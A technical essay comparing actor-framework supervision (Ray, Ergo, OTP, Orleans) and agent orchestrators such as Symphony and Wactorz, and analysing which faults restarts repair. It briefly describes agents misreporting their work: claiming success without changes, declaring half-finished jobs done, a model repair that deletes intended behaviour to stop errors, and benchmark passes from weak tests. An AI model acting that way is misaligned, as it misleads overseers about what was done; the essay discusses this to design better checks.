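Naming an actor helps a replacement orchestrator avoid starting a second subagent to charge the same customers. With the option `get_if_exists`, Ray returns the existing actor of that name instead of creating another. But it ignores any new arguments, so an orchestrator that passes in a corrected customer list would get the actor with the old list.

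Ray has separate settings for restarting an actor and for repeating the call that a crash interrupted:

| Setting | What it controls | Default | Value for no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `max_restarts` | How many times Ray restarts the actor | 0 | -1 |
| `max_task_retries` | How many times Ray retries a call to it | 0 | -1 |

Ray's `max_restarts` limits an actor's total restarts, however far apart they are. This suits agents that crash at long intervals. An orchestrator that crashes every ten minutes never reaches OTP's default limit, but with `max_restarts=3` Ray would not restart it after its fourth crash, about 40 minutes in.

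A restart runs the actor's start-up code again and does not restore its memory. Ray's documentation demonstrates this with an actor that counts its calls and crashes each time it has counted to ten. With four restarts and unlimited retries, fifty calls succeed, but the program prints 1 to 10 five times. After that, every call fails. An actor that needs its old state must save and reload it in its own code, using storage that other machines can reach, because Ray may restart the actor on a different machine.

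With retries off, Ray runs each call at most once, but the caller may get an error for a call that succeeded, for example if the actor died just after finishing. With retries on, methods "may execute twice", once on the failed actor and once on its replacement, according to a comment in the same example. Ray does not normally retry after an error that the actor's own code raises. Before turning such retries on, the programmer should make sure that the method is *idempotent*, meaning that running it several times has the same effect as running it once.

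The invoice subagent can use both settings freely. For the charging subagent, it seems best to allow restarts and turn retries off:

```python
@ray.remote(max_restarts=3, max_task_retries=0)
class ChargingSubagent:
    ...
```

A replacement is then available after a crash, but Ray doesn't resend the interrupted charge. The orchestrator's scaffolding receives an error and should treat the charge's outcome as unknown until it has checked with the payment service.

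### Ergo: links in one direction

Ergo has Erlang's links, monitors and supervisors, but a link affects only the actor that creates it. If the receipt subagent links to the orchestrator, the subagent ends when the orchestrator does, but the orchestrator survives a crash in the subagent. Ergo Framework's *Links And Monitors* gives a similar example, in which workers rely on a shared service that should not go down because one worker fails. Programmers who want Erlang's two-way tie can create a link in each direction. The options `LinkParent` and `LinkChild` create these links as the new actor starts, which avoids a gap like the one between Erlang's `spawn` and `link`.

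One-way links fit orchestrators well, because subagents usually depend on the orchestrator more than it depends on any one of them. In Ergo, these links also appear to end a subagent when its orchestrator finishes *normally*, because an exit signal's reason can be a normal end and the documentation lists no exception for that case.

However, the signal arrives as a message in a high-priority queue. A subagent waiting for its model probably has to finish that step before it reads the signal, whereas an Erlang exit signal can interrupt the wait.

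Ergo's supervisors use links in both directions, and Ergo Framework's *Supervisor* describes several defaults that differ from OTP's:

- Children are transient, not permanent.
- The limit is five restarts in five seconds, instead of one.
- A supervisor stops when all its children have ended normally. One that starts with no children and adds them later needs this feature turned off, or it ends immediately.

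The first default is better for agents with a task to finish, but an Ergo supervisor applies one restart type to all its children. In the accounts tree, the invoice subagent is transient and the other two are temporary, so Ergo would need two supervisors for them. An Ergo supervisor waits for all its children to end before it ends. Its listed shutdown steps include no time limit or forced kill, so a stuck child could block the shutdown indefinitely.

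A restarted Ergo actor is a new actor in its initial state. Ergo Framework's *Supervision Tree* advises programmers to use storage outside the actor, such as a database, for any state that must survive a restart.

### Lifetime, restart and state as separate choices

| Framework | Does an actor end with its parent? | Default after a failure | State after a restart | Waiting messages after a restart |
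|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTP, under a supervisor | Yes, in an orderly shutdown | Restarts | Initial | Lost |
| Akka and Pekko, classic | Always | Restarts | Initial | Kept, except the one that failed |
| Akka and Pekko, typed | Always | Stops | Initial | Kept, except the one that failed |
| Orleans | Has no parent | Error goes to the caller; a lost instance returns on the next message | Last saved | Not guaranteed; callers may have to send them again |
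| Ray | Yes, unless detached | Stays down after a crash | Initial, unless its own code restores more | Fail, unless retries are on |
| Ergo, under a supervisor | Yes | Restarts after an abnormal end | Initial | Probably lost |

An OTP supervisor combines three choices: it restarts its children, it stops them, and it always returns a restarted child to its initial state. A programmer can turn restarts off by making a child temporary, but cannot set the supervisor to restart a child that should outlive the supervisor, or to restore a child's state.

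In other frameworks, restarting an actor, preserving its state and tying it to a parent can be separate choices. A detached Ray actor restarts without its creator, while an ordinary one ends with its creator and never restarts by default. A resumed Akka actor keeps both its state and its parent. Orleans restores an actor's saved state even though the actor has no parent.

The accounting agents need different combinations of shutdown, restart and saved state. The invoice subagent should end with the group and can restart from nothing. The orchestrator should restart too, but its plan is worth keeping. The charging subagent must end with the group, but the list of customers it has charged must remain. Avoiding repeat charges after a restart matters more than making the restart automatic.

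## AI agent systems built on supervision

OpenAI's Symphony keeps a coding agent working on every open task in a software project, and its public specification defines when an agent restarts. Wactorz, Jido and the proposal *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* apply supervision to other kinds of agents. All four borrow from Erlang, but they differ from OTP and from each other in what counts as a finished job and when retries stop.

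### Symphony: an agent for every open ticket

In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) explain that most engineers at OpenAI could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at once. With more, they forgot which session was doing what. Symphony, the system they describe, manages the sessions instead. It reads tickets (entries in a project's task list) from a service called Linear and starts a Codex agent for each open ticket. People then review the results.

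The earliest version of Symphony was a Codex session that checked Linear and started subagents. It worked but "wasn't particularly reliable", and the published design uses ordinary code instead. This supports keeping language models out of the supervisor's role, though it is a single remark without figures.

OpenAI offers Symphony mainly as a document, the *Symphony Service Specification*, with a reference implementation in Elixir. As Lossless Group points out, the document is written for a coding agent, which can build a version in whatever language a team prefers. The specification calls the central component an "orchestrator", although the component contains no language model. It does much of what an OTP supervisor does and also chooses the next ticket, so "scheduler", which the specification also uses, is a better name.

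### One ticket, from claim to retry

Suppose the company with the automated accounts also uses Symphony for its web shop, and somebody opens a ticket to correct a rounding error on invoices. With the default settings, the ticket goes through these steps:

1. **Claim.** Every 30 seconds, the scheduler asks Linear for tickets marked "Todo" or "In Progress". It takes the most urgent first and runs at most ten agents at once. It records the claim in its own memory, so that it does not start two agents on one ticket.
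2. **Workspace.** The scheduler's worker creates a directory named after the ticket, and a script can copy the shop's code into it. Later runs on the same ticket reuse the directory.
3. **Agent run.** The worker starts Codex in that directory and sends it the ticket with the team's instructions. Codex works in turns, each of which ends when the model has finished its response. If the ticket is still open after a turn, the worker starts another in the same conversation, up to a total of 20.
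4. **Stall detection.** Each time the scheduler checks Linear, it also checks when Codex last sent an event. If more than five minutes have passed, it ends the worker and schedules a retry.
5. **Retry.** The scheduler waits, checks that the ticket is still open, and starts a new run.

Stall detection measures the time since an agent's last event, which is only a rough sign of trouble. A test run that produces no events for six minutes looks stalled, and an agent that repeats the same useless command looks healthy because it keeps sending events. The specification also limits each turn to an hour, which would stop such a loop if it stayed within one turn.

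The wait before a retry doubles after each failure, up to five minutes:

```text
delay = min(10 s × 2^(attempt − 1), 300 s)
```

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | 80 s | 160 s | 300 s |

The formula gives 320 seconds for the sixth attempt, so the five-minute cap applies from then on. The attempt number rises after a failure, but also when a retry comes due and all ten places are taken, or when Linear does not respond. A ticket can therefore reach the cap without its agent ever failing.

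### No limit on attempts

Symphony's specification sets no maximum number of attempts. The setting `max_turns` limits the turns within one session, and `max_retry_backoff_ms` limits only the wait between attempts. Unlike an OTP supervisor, Symphony's scheduler keeps retrying for as long as the ticket is open.

If Codex stalls on every attempt, each cycle eventually takes about ten minutes, half stalled and half waiting, which makes about 140 runs a day. The accounts orchestrator restarted about as often under OTP's default limit, but a programmer can lengthen that limit's period. Symphony has no such limit, so a team that wants one has to add it.

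*Agent Operations* describes the limits in another orchestrator, Symphony, which runs on Node.js and uses the same formula for delays. After 15 runs on a ticket, Symphony moves the ticket back to "todo" with a comment asking a person to look at it. It keeps the run count in a database, so restarting the orchestrator does not reset the count. If every run failed immediately, the 14 waits between runs would add up to about 50 minutes.

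That project also checks for progress. When an agent starts, the orchestrator records the latest saved version of the code. If the agent finishes without an error but has changed nothing, the run counts as stale, and after three stale runs in a row the ticket goes back to a person. This catches an agent that keeps reporting success without doing any work, which OTP would not detect. An agent that makes a pointless edit each time would still pass.

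### The ticket decides when the work is over

An OTP supervisor does not restart a transient child that exits with the reason `normal`. When a Symphony worker exits cleanly, however, the scheduler waits one second and starts a new session if the ticket is still open. The worker is therefore closer to a permanent child, except that the restarts stop once the ticket leaves its active states.

This rule suits agents, because a language model can end its turn normally without having done the job. But a clean exit also resets the restart delay. An agent that uses up its 20 turns without closing the ticket gets another 20 after one second, so it can cost more than an agent that crashes and waits five minutes to restart.

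A person stops an agent by changing its ticket, and the change takes effect at the scheduler's next check:

| State of the ticket | The agent | Its directory |
|---|---|---|
| Active, such as "In Progress" | Continues | Stays |
| Neither active nor closed, such as "Human Review" | Stops | Stays |
| Closed, such as "Done" or "Cancelled" | Stops | Disappears |
| Unknown, because Linear does not respond | Continues | Stays |

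Closing a Linear ticket to stop an agent is easier for a bookkeeper or a designer than calling a function on a supervisor. Killing the Codex program directly would not work, because the scheduler would count that as a failure and start the program again. An outage at Linear disables the stop command, so an operator also needs a way to shut down the whole service. Closing a ticket too early deletes any work that the agent has not yet copied elsewhere.

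The scheduler only reads tickets. The agent writes comments, opens pull requests (proposed code changes) and moves its ticket to the next state. If the agent moves the ticket to "Human Review" before finishing its work, the scheduler may stop it.

If an agent with general access to Linear marks another agent's ticket as "Done" by mistake, the scheduler stops the other agent and deletes its directory. Erlang has a similar weakness, because any process can send an exit signal to another whose identifier it knows. The specification recommends limiting the agent's Linear tool to the intended project, but the agent could still change other tickets in that project.

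### A flat system with dependencies

Symphony's agents can divide a large job by creating new tickets, but this does not produce a supervision tree. A ticket can be marked as blocked by another, and the scheduler will not start it while the blocking ticket is open. Kotliarskyi's team used this to delay an upgrade of React, a library for web interfaces, until agents had moved the project to a new build tool.

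The scheduler checks for blockers only while a ticket is in the "Todo" state. If somebody reopens the build-tool ticket after work on React has begun, the React agent keeps running, whereas OTP's `rest_for_one` strategy would stop and restart it. The scheduler also lacks recursive shutdown. It checks each ticket's own state, so cancelling the ticket that produced the others stops only the agent working on that ticket.

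According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration*, a developer reviews the tickets that agents create before Symphony assigns them. The specification does not require this review. Symphony can assign an agent to any new ticket in an active state, so a team that wants a review needs to have its agents create tickets in a non-active state.

### When an agent asks a question

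Suppose the rounding ticket does not state which rule the shop should follow, and Codex asks. Symphony may treat the question as a failure, end the run, wait, and start another agent, which reads the same ticket and probably asks the same question. If each agent asks almost immediately, this can happen up to 288 times a day without anyone seeing the question.

The specification makes this behaviour optional, though the text in OpenAI's April post is inconsistent. Section 10.5 of that text first leaves the handling of user input to each implementation, but later requires the run to fail immediately. An apparently later version of the *Symphony Service Specification* removes the contradiction. Its section 10.5 also allows an implementation to pass the question to an operator or answer it automatically, as long as the run does not wait forever. Section 14.1 lists a request for input as a failure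 only if the implementation's documented policy treats it as one.

An agent's question should not count as a crash. The agent could write the question in a comment and move the ticket to a state such as "Human Review", which stops the run and keeps the directory. Once somebody answers and reopens the ticket, a new run can start with the answer available.

### Recovery from the tracker and the files

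If Symphony's own service crashes, it loses its claims, retry timers and connections to running agents. The specification does not require a database to restore them. When the service restarts, it deletes the directories of closed tickets, gets the list of open tickets from Linear, and starts agents on them. Linear and the saved directories together serve the same purpose as the task record in the accounts tree.

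This simple approach is probably enough for code, since a new agent can inspect the files the previous one left. However, the attempt numbers are lost, so a ticket that had reached the five-minute delay starts again at ten seconds. The listed start-up steps also don't include searching for Codex programs that survived the crash. A program that kept running after its input closed could still be editing the directory when its replacement starts.

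The record also has gaps. If Codex opens a pull request and crashes before it moves the ticket, the ticket looks unfinished, and the next agent may open a second pull request. Symphony can pass the attempt number to the agent, so a team can instruct retrying agents to look for existing pull requests first, though whether an agent does so depends on the model.

The specification's optional extension for running agents on several machines contains more careful guidance. Once a run has produced side effects, a rerun on another machine should count as a new attempt, not as an invisible switch between machines. Implementations should also distinguish a lost connection from an agent failure, so that two machines do not work on the same ticket.

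### What a 500% increase measures

Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that some teams at OpenAI landed 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks with Symphony. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* describes the same result as a sixfold jump. The result does not test supervision, because it does not measure how often agents crashed or stalled, how many recovered after a retry, or how much the failed runs cost.

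Much of the increase may have come from changes in how people worked. Engineers no longer had to watch each session, product managers and designers could request features themselves, and teams tried more speculative ideas because each attempt took so little effort. One ticket can also produce several pull requests. To measure what supervision contributes, OpenAI would have to compare Symphony with a version that starts the same agents on the same tickets but never restarts them.

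*Symphony Elixir*, the reference implementation's README, describes the software as a prototype for evaluation only and recommends that teams build their own hardened version. The stress test of Symphony on frantic.im is only one engineer's trial.

### Wactorz: restarts that never stop

Wactorz is built for agents that must run for months, such as one that watches a camera and turns on a lamp. A user describes the task in a chat, and a language model writes a Python program that becomes a new agent in the running system. When an agent crashes, a supervisor restarts only that agent, as `one_for_one` does in OTP, but the replacement reloads the state that the crashed agent saved.

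After several crashes in a row, the delay before a restart grows to minutes and then to as much as an hour, but the supervisor never stops retrying. The paper *Wactorz* argues that an outage usually ends, and that an agent that stopped for good would stay down until somebody noticed. This makes sense for a lamp's agent, since an hourly attempt uses few resources and nobody wants to restart the agent by hand after every network fault. It makes less sense for the charging subagent, whose next attempt may come hours later, when the bookkeeper has already dealt with the unpaid invoices.

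The one exception in Wactorz is an agent whose code does not compile. The monitoring component reports the failure to the user and leaves the agent stopped, because running the same code again would produce the same error.

Wactorz also saves its list of agents, so agents that users added while it was running return after a reboot, unlike children added to a running OTP supervisor.

When an agent's code repeatedly raises errors, Wactorz sends the code and the error report to a language model, which rewrites the code. In the demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counted the people seen by a camera and divided by zero when the count reached 10. The agent failed three times in four seconds. The model repaired the code, and the count continued to 11 and 12 without resetting.

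But the user had asked for the division, and the repair removed it. The paper acknowledges that a repair restores "liveness, not intent". Wactorz saves the altered code, so later restarts use it too. An Erlang supervisor restarts a process from code that a programmer wrote and tested, whereas Wactorz may restart an agent from code that a model guessed would stop the errors. If the charging subagent crashed on a check for duplicate charges, deleting the check would keep it running but could let duplicate charges through.

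When Wactorz moves an agent between machines, it stops the agent, sends its state to the new machine and waits for confirmation. If none arrives, it sends the new machine a command to drop the agent and restarts it on the old one. If the agent had already started on the new machine when the network failed, both copies could presumably run for a while, as can happen after a `noconnection` signal in Erlang.

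The evidence for Wactorz's reliability is one recorded run of one scenario, which took less than four minutes and cost $0.13 in model usage. The paper reports no repair success rates for different models or faults. It mentions a suite of 500 test files, which can help find bugs in Wactorz but does not show how its agents behave over months.

### Jido: consistent state inside the agent

Jido is an open-source agent framework for Elixir that runs agents as `gen_server` processes under OTP supervision. An agent decides what to do through a function that takes its current state and an instruction, and returns the complete new state and a list of *directives*, such as sending a message or starting another agent. The runtime then carries out the directives. If the function fails halfway, it leaves no half-changed state behind.

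This consistency covers only the agent's own data, so a well-formed state can still be wrong about the outside world. Suppose the charging subagent's function returns a state in which customer 14 has paid, together with a directive to charge the card. If the program saves that state and the process dies before charging the card, the replacement process starts from a record of a payment that never happened. If the program saves the state only after the charge, a crash between the two steps leaves a real payment missing from the saved state.

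Jido's design makes an agent's decisions easy to test, because a test can call the function that makes them and inspect the directives it returns without carrying them out. These tests do not measure how well a running agent recovers from a crash.

### *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*: restarts with a classification

Before deciding how to respond to an error, the system in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* sorts it into one of three classes:

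- **Transient**, such as a tool that timed out. The worker may try again.
- **Deterministic**, such as a missing permission. The same attempt would fail again, so the task stops and goes to a higher level.
- **Systemic**, affecting several groups of agents or the control software. An emergency stop applies to the whole organisation.

The proposal also redefines `rest_for_one` to restart the workers that depend on the failed worker's output, rather than those that started after it. For the accounts, a faulty invoice list therefore affects the charging and receipt subagents regardless of the order in which they started. Anything they produced from the list also counts as unverified until somebody checks it.

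As in OTP, exceeding *N* restarts within a period *T* triggers an escalation. The prototype uses values such as three for *N*, which the paper describes as adjustable. The escalation includes what the worker believes it achieved, the evidence for that, its confidence and the cost so far. This would be much more useful to a bookkeeper who receives the failed task than an exit reason such as `shutdown`.

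However, recovery can require more people or agents than in OTP. When a group's workspace becomes corrupted, a monitoring agent supplies evidence, a reviewer approves the recovery, and ordinary code rebuilds the workspace. Requiring approval is sensible before repeating a payment, but it could leave an agent that only reads invoices waiting for a reviewer that is busy or has also failed.

The August 2026 draft describes a prototype and small-sample tests, makes no general performance claim and leaves larger trials to a later paper. It suggests a useful measure for those trials, which is the number of faulty results further down the chain divided by the number of original faults. A supervision tree that stops errors from spreading should keep this ratio low. Counting restarts alone would miss an agent that recovers promptly but passes on a wrong invoice.

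### Do agents need Erlang's runtime?

Symphony's choice of Elixir pleased many Elixir programmers. In a forum thread started by dimamik, one user quotes the project's explanation that Erlang's runtime is good at supervising long-running processes and that developers can change Symphony's code without stopping the agents. Another user posts a summary of a podcast in which the team's lead also credits the runtime with support for "resumability". That last advantage is doubtful in Symphony's case, because work resumes after a service crash using the ticket in Linear and the directory on disk, which a program in any language can read.

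A broader objection is that the runtime should matter little, because agents spend most of their time waiting for models, tests and other outside services. Symphony runs ten agents by default, far fewer than the processes in Armstrong's telephone exchange. Each agent is a separate Codex program rather than an Erlang process, and Erlang's memory isolation does not protect the files it edits. OpenAI also had Codex build Symphony in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and it succeeded in every language. However, that exercise tested whether the specification was clear, not how well each version handled crashes.

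A supervisor has to keep working while everything else waits, and ordinary runtimes make this harder. The Node.js project in *Agent Operations* gives each agent a timer that kills it after 20 minutes. Its developers had to add a second check in the orchestrator because the timer may not go off if Node.js's event loop, which handles all events in turn, gets stuck. Wactorz has a similar weakness because its agents share one Python program. It runs ordinary hand-written functions on separate threads so that a slow one does not hold up the others, but agents in the same program are not isolated from each other. On the BEAM, Erlang's virtual machine, a busy Erlang process does not hold up the others in this way.

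Both sides seem right about different systems. If the agents' own code runs inside the runtime, as in Wactorz and Jido, Erlang's isolation and scheduling prevent faults that a Python or Node.js programmer has to guard against one by one. If the agents are external programs, as in Symphony, the runtime protects only the scheduler, and the rules for retries and tickets matter more. Symphony is written in Elixir and has no limit on attempts, and moving it to another language would not add one.

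A direct comparison would take OpenAI fairly little work, because it has already had Codex implement the same specification in six languages. OpenAI could give each version the same tickets, kill agents and block timers at random, and count the tickets that end up with no agent or with two.

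## Which faults a restart repairs

Automatic restart is based on the assumption that most faults are caused by temporary conditions, which a replacement started a moment later will probably not meet. If the invoice subagent crashes because the network dropped for a second, its replacement will probably succeed. If it crashes on an invoice dated 30 February, the replacement reads the same invoice and crashes too. A supervisor treats both crashes alike, so its usefulness depends on how common each kind of fault is.

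### Faults that vanish on a second try

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, names two kinds of fault. A *Bohrbug*, named after Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes a failure every time. A *Heisenbug*, named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to disappear when somebody looks for it. Gray, who worked at the computer maker Tandem, conjectured that most faults in production software are Heisenbugs. Bohrbugs are easy to reproduce, so reviews, tests and months of use remove most of them. The remaining faults cause failures only under rare conditions, such as when a device misbehaves briefly or two processes reach the same data in an unlucky order (a *race condition*).

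Gray tested this on the error logs of one program, the spooler, from several dozen systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped, and a partner process retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. Only one of the 132 software faults was a Bohrbug.

He also cites a study of IBM's MVS operating system with a less striking result. About 90% of the faults in its system software had a recovery routine, and the routines kept the system running in 76% of those cases, so the system recovered from about 68% of the faults overall.

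### Bug reports with the opposite pattern

Bug reports from three open-source programs in the late 1990s suggest that restarts rarely help. The programs were the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. Researchers selected 139 serious bugs, mostly ones that made a program crash, hang or return an error. From the reports and the developers' fixes, they judged whether each failure would happen again if the program recovered and repeated the operation:

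| Program | Fails every time | Needs a condition that usually lasts | Needs a condition that usually passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| GNOME | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| MySQL | 38 | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 113 (81%) | 14 (10%) | 12 (9%) |

One version of Apache crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long web address, and MySQL crashed when somebody counted the rows of an empty table. Typical examples of lasting and passing conditions are a full disk and a slow network connection, respectively. By this count, a retry would have worked for about one bug in eleven.

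### Why the two counts differ

Gray counted failures, while the open-source researchers counted bugs. A race condition that causes a hundred failures appears a hundred times in an error log but only once in a list of bugs. It may not appear in the list at all, because users may not report a crash they cannot reproduce.

Another difference is that Tandem's programs had gone through long testing, while the open-source programs quickly gained new features, each of which can bring new Bohrbugs. Even at Tandem, Gray found that new products with recurring problems caused about a third of the 166 system failures that customers reported over seven months. Software for AI agents is also new and changes quickly, so it probably has more Bohrbugs than Tandem's spooler did.

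The two counts also assume different kinds of recovery. The open-source count assumes a mechanism that restores the program's entire state and repeats the same request. Tandem's partner processes often did less. A later study of Tandem's operating system found that the partner processes recovered from 82% of software faults, but in many of these cases the partner had started from a different state or had never repeated the failed task, and some of the faults had affected only the partner. Without these cases, the share of passing faults falls to 29%.

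An Erlang restart can recover from more faults than the mechanism imagined in the open-source study, because the replacement process doesn't inherit the old one's leaked memory, its damaged data, or the message that caused the crash. A web server can therefore keep serving pages after a Bohrbug causes a crash, because the next visitor asks for a different page, though the visitor who triggered the crash still gets an error.

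A restarted agent usually gets the same task. The clean state helps, but a task that triggered a Bohrbug in the agent's tools or scaffolding will probably trigger it again.

### Restarting the smallest part first

In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested clean restarts on a running online auction site, which they had adapted so that all its important data lay outside its small components. They injected 26 types of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data. A recovery manager restarted the smallest suspect component first. If that failed, it restarted larger parts, then the whole server program, then the operating system, and finally alerted a person.

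Restarting components alone let the site serve its users again for 17 of the 26 fault types, and two more needed no restart. The other seven affected the data stores or software below the application, such as the operating system.

Small restarts also lost far less work. In one test with 500 simulated users and three faults, restarting the server program caused 11,752 requests to fail, while restarting components caused 233 to fail. A component restarted in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and the server program took 19 seconds.

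Wrong data was harder to repair. In five of the tests, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong value, for example by swapping two users' identifiers. The site resumed service each time, but in four cases somebody might still have to correct the database by hand. Restarting the whole server program would not have helped. A wrong amount in the invoice list is the same kind of fault.

Candea and colleagues found no systematic study of faults in such systems, so they chose the faults on the advice of engineers in industry. The 19 out of 26 is therefore not an estimate of what share of real failures a restart cures.

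Their site also handled many short requests, so a restart interrupted little work. They calculate that component restarts would still cause fewer failed requests than server restarts even if 98% of the alarms that triggered them were false. An agent that has worked for an hour loses much more in a restart, so its supervisor can tolerate far fewer false alarms. The supervisor should still restart the smallest part first. If the invoice subagent's file reader crashes, for example, the system should restart the file reader and leave the subagent's conversation alone.

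### What "nine nines" can show

Erlang's best-known reliability figure comes from the AXD301, an Ericsson network switch with more than a million lines of Erlang code. In the abstract of a 2009 talk, *Erlang*, Armstrong credits the switch with "nine nines" of reliability, or 99.9999999%. In a question on a programmers' forum, *Erlang's 99.9999999% (nine nines) reliability*, Ning (2011) calculates that this would allow 0.63 seconds of downtime in 20 years and asks how that is possible.

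The 20 years appear to be a misunderstanding. In a reply to Ning, Edwin Fine recalls a 2010 talk by Mats Cronqvist, a member of the AXD301 team. According to Cronqvist, the figure was British Telecom's and covered a trial of five *node-years* (the running time of all the machines added together). Fine believes the trial ran from January to September 2002, with 14 machines carrying live traffic by the end. Cronqvist said the trial did not represent the switch's whole history or Erlang in general, and he was unhappy that Armstrong kept quoting the figure. This is one listener's account of a talk, but it is more specific than the other available evidence. The figure also appeared in a slide presentation about an 11-machine system, with no record of how anyone calculated it.

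Five node-years is about 158 million seconds, so nine nines would allow 0.16 seconds of downtime in the whole trial. Almost any outage would last longer, so the figure probably means that British Telecom saw none. Wiger (2002), in *maintenance people are getting bored*, translates a statement made that year by a British Telecom employee. The employee said the network had not had an outage so far and worried that the maintenance staff would forget their skills.

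A trial without outages can still only set an upper limit on how often they happen. A common statistical rule divides three by the observation time to get the highest rate that is plausible at 95% confidence:

```text
3 / 5 node-years = 0.6 outages per node-year
```

If each outage lasted five minutes, this rate would mean three minutes of downtime a year, or about 99.9994% availability. The trial is therefore compatible with five nines as well as nine nines. Five nines is still very good, and some of Fine's sources consider it more realistic.

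The figure also reflects more than the effect of restarts. The AXD301 had duplicate hardware and kept records of established calls on a backup machine, so a call could survive the loss of a whole computer.

In one of Ericsson's trouble reports, a process crashed repeatedly while collecting performance measurements because a function did not handle one type of equipment. The crashes stopped when somebody turned the measurements off. No restart could have fixed this Bohrbug, but process isolation kept it from disturbing calls. The switch's engineers found that restarting a failed process with the same arguments often worked. When it did not, restarting the level above generally did not help either, so they kept their supervision trees flat.

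### How agents fail, and what a supervisor sees

An OTP supervisor reacts when a process ends. Many agent failures leave the process running or let it exit with the reason `normal`:

| Failure | Does the agent's process crash? | Does a clean restart help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model service times out or enforces a rate limit | Only if the scaffolding does not catch the error | Yes, once the service accepts calls again, but waiting also works and keeps the conversation |
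| A tool crashes | Often not, because the scaffolding can report the error to the model | Only if the tool restarts too and the input did not cause the crash |
| The conversation is full of errors | Usually not, unless it outgrows the context window | Often, because the replacement starts without it |
| The agent follows a wrong plan | No | Sometimes, because a new run may choose another plan |
| The task is impossible | Usually not | No |
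| The agent gives a confident wrong answer | No | Sometimes, but nothing triggers the restart |

Rate limits are the closest match to Gray's passing conditions, but a restart can make the problem worse. A rate limit caps how many requests or how much text a provider accepts per minute, and a restarted agent uses up more of that limit by reading its instructions and files again.

A conversation full of errors resembles damaged memory in an ordinary program. The model rereads the conversation at each step, so a false assumption from the third step can still affect the thirtieth. If the invoice subagent treats all amounts as dollars early on, although half are in euros, each later calculation will seem to confirm the mistake. A replacement starts without the assumption, but it will probably make it again if a misleading line in the company's instructions caused it.

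An agent given an impossible task, such as charging a customer whose invoice is missing, may report the problem, invent an amount, or keep searching the same folder until it reaches a limit. Only the last is likely to cause a restart, and the replacement agent will not find the invoice either.

The scaffolding can turn some hidden failures into crashes by checking intermediate results and outputs, as Gray recommends for ordinary processes. For the invoice subagent, ordinary code could add up the lines of each invoice and end the process abnormally if the sum differs from the printed total. The supervisor could then restart an agent that had misread a number. The check would miss an invoice in the wrong currency, because its lines would still add up.

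### Why a second attempt can succeed

Ordinary code fails the same way every time under the same input and conditions, but a language model usually does not, because the software running it normally picks each piece of text partly at random. A second agent with identical instructions can therefore make a different plan. A mistake by the model may vanish on retry even if nothing else has changed, much like a Heisenbug. A missing invoice or a wrong tax rate in the instructions resembles a Bohrbug, because every new agent receives the same faulty material.

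The supervisor cannot tell the two apart from one failure, but repeated failures are informative. Suppose 20% of a company's tasks are impossible as written, and an agent has a 60% chance of completing any other task at each attempt. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and the company recognises every failure:

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the task is impossible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
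|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 48% |
| 1 | 38% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 23% |
| 3 | 80% | 12% |

Retrying is still reasonable after one failure, but after three a person should probably read the task. Although the percentages are invented, the pattern holds whenever some tasks are impossible, because each failure makes it more likely that the fault is in the task. The benefit of retrying probably falls faster in practice, because every copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge, which makes real attempts less independent than those in this example.

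Retries also depend on a reliable check of the result. Suppose an agent keeps attempting an impossible task, and each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the check. After five attempts, the chance that the system has accepted a wrong answer is:

```text
1 − 0.9^5 = 41%
```

More restarts can therefore turn a visible failure into a hidden one. Imperfect checks are a real problem in testing agents. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether agents can repair real software. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, reports that a substantial share of the recorded successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the models' training data, rather than from genuine repairs.

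### A fresh start or the same conversation

After a failure, the scaffolding can start a new conversation or ask the model to try again in the old one. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models did not reliably improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside information. Asking the invoice subagent to check its work may therefore achieve little unless the request includes new evidence, such as a list of the invoices whose totals do not add up.

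A clean restart removes the faulty reasoning, but it also removes the evidence of what failed. A compromise is to start a new conversation with a short note about the failure, such as "the total of invoice 14 does not match its lines". Ordinary code should write the note where possible, because a note written by the failed agent may pass on the misunderstanding that caused the failure.

A fair experiment would save an agent's conversation and files at the moment it fails, then run three continuations from that point:

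- The same conversation, with the error message added.
- A new conversation with the same files.
- A new conversation with the same files and a short note about the failure.

All three would need the same budget for model calls, because a new conversation spends part of its budget on rereading the files. Results vary between runs, so the experimenters would have to repeat each one many times. They would also have to report temporary outages, model mistakes and impossible tasks separately, because all three would look good in a test with many outages and useless in one with many impossible tasks. Comparing a fresh attempt with no second attempt would only show that two tries are better than one.

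### Failures that never appear as crashes

Chen and colleagues describe three typical failures in long tasks: an agent loses track of an earlier decision, drifts away from its goal, or declares a half-finished job done. All three can happen without the process crashing. If the receipt subagent writes to 30 of 40 customers and reports that it has finished, it exits normally and its supervisor doesn't restart it.

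Systems with several agents can also fail through poor coordination. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* cites MAST, an analysis of 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. MAST places common failures in three areas:

- The specification and design of the system.
- The alignment between agents, for example when two agents work from different assumptions.
- The checking of results and the decision when to stop.

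These areas group failures by where they arise. Whether a failure triggers a restart depends on how the process ends, so the areas do not give the share that would. A poorly specified task might make a tool crash or lead an agent to invent an amount and exit normally. An agent that stops too early also exits normally, while one that never stops may run until a time limit ends it.

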